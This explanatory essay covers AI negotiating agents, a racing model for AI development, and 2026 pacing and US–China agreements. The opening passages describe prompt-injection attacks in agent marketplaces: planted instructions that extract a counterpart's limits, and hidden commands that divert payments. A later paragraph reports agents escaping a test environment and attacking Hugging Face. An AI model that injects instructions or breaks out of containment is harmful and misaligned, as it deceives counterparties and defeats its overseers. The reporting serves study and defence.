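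The agent that claimed the most value put text in its messages that the other model treated as instructions, which made that model reveal what it was prepared to offer. The agent then questioned every proposal that fell short of that. The other agents rated it among the worst 4%, and because the competition also counted satisfaction, it did not win. In a real purchase from a stranger, the victim's low opinion might have no consequences for the attacker.

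Stronger models resisted such attacks much better in the marketplace. Bansal and colleagues let businesses add false claims to their descriptions, such as invented awards, made-up reviews and warnings that rival restaurants were unsafe. Other descriptions contained hidden commands to choose the business. The commands often diverted every payment by GPT-4o and two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash withstood everything except the most forceful commands. This failure comes from the model and has clearly become rarer. But the researchers wrote their attacks in advance, and a business with money at stake would keep revising its text until something worked. Marketplaces can reduce the danger by having agents exchange prices and quantities in fixed fields, with as little free text as possible.

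### How much the instructions matter

In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, every agent used the same model, so the large differences in results came from the instructions people had written. The best all-round agent reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations. It ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 93rd for value claimed and the 97th for the other side's satisfaction. Before making any offer, it had been told to set out its goals, work out what each item was worth, set a walk-away price, consider what the other side might want, and compare several strategies. Its author also told it how to keep its preparatory notes from the other side.

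By contrast, Anthropic found little evidence that telling agents to bargain aggressively got people better prices. Some employees asked for friendly bargaining, and others told their agents to negotiate hard and start with low offers. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After allowing for this, the effect shrank to about $1, which could be chance. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. The agents did follow instructions about style. One employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent kept up the persona while bargaining a bicycle down from $75 to $65. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompts do affect how well their agents perform.

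Differences in the instructions and the models may explain why the two findings differ. The competitors could test and rewrite their instructions over several rounds, and the winner's instructions described a procedure that GPT-4o-mini would not have followed unprompted. The employees' instructions mostly described an attitude, and a model like Opus may already prepare well enough that being told to "negotiate hard" adds nothing. If so, careful instructions should matter less as models improve. The September 2026 experiment suggests the same. Anthropic re-ran each market for books dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected the outcomes more than the instructions did.

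Poor instructions therefore do little harm, and good ones do little to make up for a cheap model. Facts about the principal still matter, whatever the model. Asking prices explained most of the aggressive sellers' gains, and an agent cannot tell from the word "aggressive" what a bicycle is worth to its owner.

### From haggling to bargaining between states

If two states sent AI delegates to negotiate, some of these problems would be more serious. The side with the weaker model might not notice that it was getting the worse terms. An attacker would gain far more from a hidden instruction in a draft treaty than from one in a restaurant's description. A government's aims are also harder to convey to an agent than a person's taste in books, especially when ministries disagree.

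Most of these numbers do not apply to bargaining between states. In these experiments, both sides ended up where they had started if the agents failed to reach a deal. A state's BATNA may include an arms race or an attack, so it depends on what the other side does next. None of the agents could make a threat and carry it out, or bind itself by showing its code. None of the studies set out to test delegates that insist on different principles of fair division, the cause of failure that Stastny and colleagues examined. The agents also did not have to enforce their deals, because the simulated marketplace transferred the money and Anthropic's employees met in person to hand over the snowboard and the ping-pong balls.

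The remedies differ too. A shopper can accept a small rate of bad purchases because the good ones make up for them, but a state may sign only one treaty on a subject. A spending cap works well for purchases because a price is a single number that software can compare with a limit, but officials would have to read a clause on inspections to judge whether it goes beyond a delegate's mandate. They would usually have time, unlike the owner of an agent that closes a deal in seconds.

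The results on warmth may be the most relevant, because they concern the risk of no agreement. A delegate that gives up a few points to make a deal more likely seems a good choice when failure to agree could mean war. But the evidence comes from copies of one small model bargaining over a lease and a chair, with no history of hostility between them. A rival could also demand more if it knew the delegate was built to avoid failure.

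## Using such protocols to reduce racing over powerful AI

Critch studied jointly owned systems because he hoped that they would prevent races. Critch's argument has four steps:

1. Two states or companies that cannot agree on what a shared system should do will each build their own.
2. They then compete under time pressure, so each has less time to make its system safe.
3. They are more likely to give up on sharing if the bargaining is difficult or the result looks unattractive.
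4. Better bargaining methods therefore make a race less likely and leave more time for safety work.

In his interview with Filan, he added that sharing powerful technology is fairer, and that people who can share something don't have to fight over it.

There is a formal model of how competition makes AI development less safe. There is less support for the idea that rivals fail to cooperate because bargaining is difficult. They may understand an offer and still reject it because each expects to win.

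### Why rivals cut corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster for a team.

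Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. The lower safety also costs it ε/*n*, because the extra danger comes from this team only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the cost balance when

$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

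or, if that is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. More rivals make each team less careful because it is less likely to be the one whose shortcuts matter.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
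|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the chance of disaster, and having fewer teams usually does too. But having fewer teams can increase it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than shortcuts. With µ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 0.5% with five teams and 2.1% with two. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

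In the model, risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, because a team that knows it is weak cuts more corners on safety, as does a leader that knows a rival is close. Once teams know their own capabilities, sharing that information with each other lowers the risk in the bottom half of the table, but with two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, it raises the risk from 33% to 42%.

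A joint project reduces the number of teams and the enmity between them. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, sharing discoveries and building trust, but they don't model how rivals would agree to these steps.

The model's inventors acknowledge that it leaves out a great deal. It assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other and that teams choose their safety levels only once. In reality, teams can respond to smaller accidents by taking more care. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on its next AI model. This was more caution than the model would predict in the middle of a race, although it came only after the accident. The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can do harm,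 but most of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI was still testing.

### When both sides expect to win

As with Alice and Bob's fight over the cake, optimism can prevent a deal even if everyone accepts that a race is dangerous. In an invented example, two sides can race to build a powerful AI or build one together. Winning is worth 100 to either side, losing is worth 20 and a catastrophe is worth 0. The race has a 30% chance of catastrophe and the joint project 10%. A side that gives itself a probability *p* of winning expects

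$$0.7\,\big(100p+20(1-p)\big)=14+56p$$

from racing. If each side gives itself a 50% chance, racing is worth 42 to each. An equal share of the joint project is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45, so both prefer to share.

If each side gives itself a 70% chance of winning, racing appears to be worth 53.2 to each. They would need a total of 106.4 to give it up, but the joint project is worth only 90, so no fixed split satisfies both. A fixed split can satisfy both only if their estimates add up to no more than about 111%. Sides of unequal strength can still meet this condition. If both agree that the chances are 80% and 20%, they need only 58.8 and 25.2, a total of 84.

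A bet like the one on the cake's colour can rescue the deal. Suppose the two sides disagree about some event that both can observe, and each is 70% confident in its own forecast. They agree that whoever is right will get 80% of the joint project and the other 20%. Each then expects

$$0.9\,(0.7\times 80+0.3\times 20)=55.8$$

which is more than the 53.2 it expects from racing. If they then learn that the race and the event are both 50–50, the contract is still worth 45 to each, compared with 42 for racing. So it doesn't depend on either side's delusions to be worth having.

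The contract needs a test that both sides accept and neither can influence. Whether an AI system reaches a certain score by June would be a poor test, because the sides build the systems. The contract also needs enforcement, because the loser of the bet gets a share worth only 18. Losing a race is worth 14, so the loser would rather leave and race if it thought it had more than a 7% chance of winning. A 73/27 split is about the mildest that both sides would accept in advance, and even then the loser would leave if it thought its chance was above 18%.

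The bet therefore seems unsuitable for two states that keep their own laboratories. It could work if the joint project had absorbed the people and machines needed for a separate attempt, but then each side would have to give up its ability to race before knowing whether it had won the bet. Comparing evidence first looks safer. If both sides put their chances at 70%, at least one must be overconfident. If discussion brought both estimates down to 55%, an equal split would be enough.

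The example also depends on how dangerous the two sides think racing is. A race without a catastrophe is worth 120 in total, more than the 100 from a successful joint project, so safety is the only reason to share. If both sides are equally likely to win and think a race has less than a 25% chance of catastrophe, they will race. Critch's argument is therefore about institutions that have come to understand the risks.

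Bargaining can even encourage a race. If the two sides agree that their chances are equal, Nash's product rule gives each of them 45. Suppose one side then invests in its own AI until both agree that its chance of winning is 70%. It now expects 53.2 from racing and the other side expects 30.8, so the same rule gives them 56.2 and 33.8. The investment gains that side 11.2 in the negotiations, although neither side has raced to the end. Each side therefore has reason to build up its capabilities until they sign an agreement. An early agreement avoids this. A rule that ignored strength in a race would too, but the stronger side could refuse it.

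### Sharing control, slowing down and getting help

Joint ownership of an AI system is the most demanding use of these methods. Critch and Russell note that their theorem has implications for treaties and joint ventures. Besides a policy, the parties would have to agree on matters such as who holds the computers and who may change the program. None of the 2026 agreements described below creates such a system.

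Rivals can instead keep separate systems and make conditional agreements about how fast they develop them. They need to agree on conditions, but not on everything a powerful AI should do. Suppose each of four companies states how many of the others must pause before it will pause too. Company A needs one other, B needs two, and C and D need all three. A program can start with every willing company and repeatedly remove any whose condition is not met. Here every condition is met, so all four companies pause.

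If D now refuses, C drops out, then B, and finally A, so one refusal ends the whole pause. But C's strict condition also keeps D from working while the others pause. If B and C had each required only one other company to pause, the pause would have survived D's refusal, but D would have gained an advantage by refusing. Designers therefore have to choose between a pause that discourages free riding and one that can survive it.

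The third use is to have AI help write, negotiate and check agreements. A model could look for contradictions between drafts or suggest wording that meets both sides' objections. This use requires the least trust, because officials can read a draft before accepting it. It also does the least to stop a race, since even a well-written treaty needs inspectors.

### What AI companies proposed and signed

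Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, that companies should develop their most capable systems more slowly so that safety research could keep up. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build better AI. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei did not propose a moratorium. His plan has three steps, starting with independent evaluators who work inside each company and have much the same access as its employees. The later steps involve coordination across the industry and between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX joined the call the same day.

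A program like the one for the four companies could start and end such a slowdown. But the companies would first have to define a measure of progress, a level that triggers the slowdown and a test that ends it, which is much harder than counting pledges. The evaluators could supply the program's inputs if the companies and the public trust them.

That trust is already in dispute. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article, objects that METR, one of the organisations Amodei had in mind, has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator that depends on the company it evaluates for income has a reason to overlook problems. Companies could weaken this incentive by paying into a common fund that assigns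 evaluators at random. Somebody would still have to choose the pool of evaluators.

Amodei wrote that regulation would be the most effective way to set the pace because it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate. In the four-company example, a law binding D would keep the other three in the pause.

The US government chose a different approach on 29 September, when President Trump and the leaders of large technology companies adopted the White House Accord on Superintelligence. Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026), an opinion article that welcomes the accord, describes it as a pledge of internal controls and voluntary external audits, in contrast to the slowdown that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted. Software could record whether an audit took place and publish the auditor's signed findings. These steps might make each company more careful, but they don't address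 its fear that being careful will let a rival get ahead.

### What the United States and China agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed a few days earlier to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. China described the dialogue as being about AI, while the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

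A channel for incidents could stop an accident from starting a conflict, though it does not slow anyone down. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government website. It is unclear how one government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

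The value of the channel depends on details that were still undecided in November. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end. An incident could mean a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash. Software could authenticate messages, keep a record that neither side can change and alert officials when a report meets the definition. An AI mediator might help write the definition. It could test each draft on hundreds of invented cases and show the two governments which ones they would classify differently, though they would still have to settle those cases themselves.

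The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. The United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology only days before.

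A weapons system could require an officer's signature before acting, but a signature only shows that someone approved, not that they had time to think. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned VOA that commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits define which decisions humans must make.

| Proposal or agreement | What it specifies | What software could carry out |
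|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | Evaluators inside companies, then coordinated slowing | Check agreed conditions, then start and end a slowdown |
| White House accord | Internal controls and voluntary external audits | Record audits and publish signed findings |
| US–China channel and dialogue | A line for AI incidents and regular exchanges of views | Authenticate messages and flag reports that meet a definition |
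| US–China understanding on military AI | Human involvement in military decisions | Require a person's approval before a weapon acts |

The two governments remained far from sharing a system or agreeing on a pace. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump felt free to allow talks because the president was confident the United States was ahead. That confidence may make it easier to start a dialogue, but in the invented example it also makes an equal split unacceptable.

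These events also show that a state is rarely a single principal. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. In early December, days before another meeting between Trump and Xi, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that the US and Chinese armed forces were working on a memorandum to prevent accidents. It said progress had been slow amid differing views within the US administration. A delegate that negotiates for such a government needs to know whose instructions to follow, and the other side needs to know whether those instructions will still hold after the next election.

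### Catching a cheat

Any agreement to share or slow down tempts each side to continue in secret. Suppose the two sides in the invented example have joined the project with equal shares, worth 45 to each. If one side secretly builds its own system and isn't caught, it has an 80% chance of winning a race, a prospect worth 58.8 to it. If inspectors catch it, the two sides return to a race at even odds, which is worth 42 to it. Cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is above 82%.

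Penalties lower the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If the other side could respond by cutting the cheat's chance of winning to 30%, a cheat who was caught would be left with 30.8. A 50% chance of detection would then be enough to deter cheating. A ban on selling the cheat advanced chips might have this effect, but a country already under the ban has less to lose by cheating.

Neither the US nor China has explained how anyone would monitor their understanding on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They also have yet to define what counts as a major military operation or what human participation it requires. No technology can verify compliance without these definitions.

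Large data centres are easier to find than the software that runs in them, so a limit on computing power might be easier to monitor. But TechRadar reports that Chinese organisations have rented computing capacity abroad without buying the restricted chips, an arrangement that new US rules target. Counting only the chips inside a country would miss this capacity, so an inspector would also need records from the owners of data centres elsewhere, who may not be parties to the agreement.

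The methods for inspecting programs described earlier could help check what runs on a known machine, but they cannot detect undeclared machines.

Inspection could make a race more dangerous if the agreement later fails. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, rivals with high enmity can become more reckless when they learn how close their capabilities are. To limit this risk, inspectors could report only whether each side has kept to the agreed limits, without disclosing its exact capabilities. A calculation that keeps its inputs secret could support this, though even such a limited report would reveal some information.

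### Antitrust law and those left out

Competing companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Holland & Knight explain that such an agreement could count as a restriction on output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported one attempt to change this. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

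Current and former antitrust officials have mostly been sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse.

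Kanter's answer covers some kinds of cooperation better than others. A 2014 policy statement reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats, and AI companies could probably share warnings about dangerous behaviour in their models similarly. But as Mondaq points out, the statement does not settle whether AI companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

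Mondaq advises companies to define their cooperation narrowly, limit exchanges of sensitive information and keep making their own decisions. Software could help limit those exchanges by comparing the four companies' conditions without revealing any company's plans to the others. But the result would still be a joint decision to slow down, which is what concerns the regulators. A company that wanted certainty could ask the Justice Department to review the arrangement first, or the government could impose the slowdown itself.

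The law protects people who take no part in the negotiations, including customers, who may pay more for older products, and new companies, which may have to follow rules written by established ones. The American Conservative expects Amodei's proposals to create a cartel that benefits large companies such as Anthropic. Townhall makes a similar complaint and adds that models with publicly available weights already process more than a third of the text that businesses run through AI. An agreement between two or three leading companies would therefore leave out much of the market and might send customers to developers who take fewer precautions.

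This conflicts with the racing model, in which fewer teams usually mean less danger. A possible compromise is to limit agreements to specific tests that any developer can take, let outsiders see the results, and set an end date for the agreements. Newcomers could then compete on the same terms, though testing would still cost a small company proportionally more.

Countries outside an agreement are in a similar position. If a joint American and Chinese system cut the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 10%, every country would benefit from the lower risk, but the others would have no say in what the system did with its power. Giving them seats in the negotiations would make bargaining harder, and the two strongest parties might prefer to continue without them. The policy could at least include guarantees for outsiders, but someone outside the agreement would need the means to enforce them.

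### The need for a safe machine and the Cold War precedent

People can't share an AI system until it works. Critch says that aligning an AI with a single person's values is already difficult, and his paper assumes that a solution will eventually exist. A race could end before then. A trustworthy superhuman mediator can't prevent a race to build the first trustworthy superhuman AI, because the mediator would itself be such an AI.

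The parties can still agree on ownership and priorities before they know how to build the system, while none is close to winning. Conditional pauses don't need advanced AI, because a one-page program could compare the companies' pledges. Governments that use AI to draft a treaty can each check the text with their own model. Two models from different countries could miss the same problems, but they are unlikely to be secretly loyal to the same party.

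The historical record is less encouraging. When Filan asked whether social choice research had helped people cooperate, Critch leaned towards no. He recalled that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had commissioned game theorists including Robert Aumann and Thomas Schelling to devise protocols for nuclear disarmament. By his account, they tried in earnest and admitted they could not find one. He was speaking from memory, but he had good reason to want a happier story, since his own work builds on social choice theory and bargaining theory, which both took shape during the Cold War.

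Critch replied that few brilliant people have worked on these questions since, and that increasingly capable AI might draw them back. He had also written in 2017 that machines would bring new means of cooperation. Cold War negotiators could not exchange programs that verified each other or calculate with secret inputs. Such tools are a reason to try again only if the earlier attempts failed for lack of them. They would have changed little if those attempts failed because neither side would let the other's inspectors in.

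The theorists' failure also did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. Under the treaty, they destroyed 2,692 missiles and sent inspectors to each other's bases. Diplomats achieved this for one class of weapon without a general theory of disarmament, which suggests starting with narrow agreements on AI as well. AI agreements would be harder to verify, however, because inspectors could watch a missile being cut up, but nobody can confirm that a deleted AI model was the only copy.
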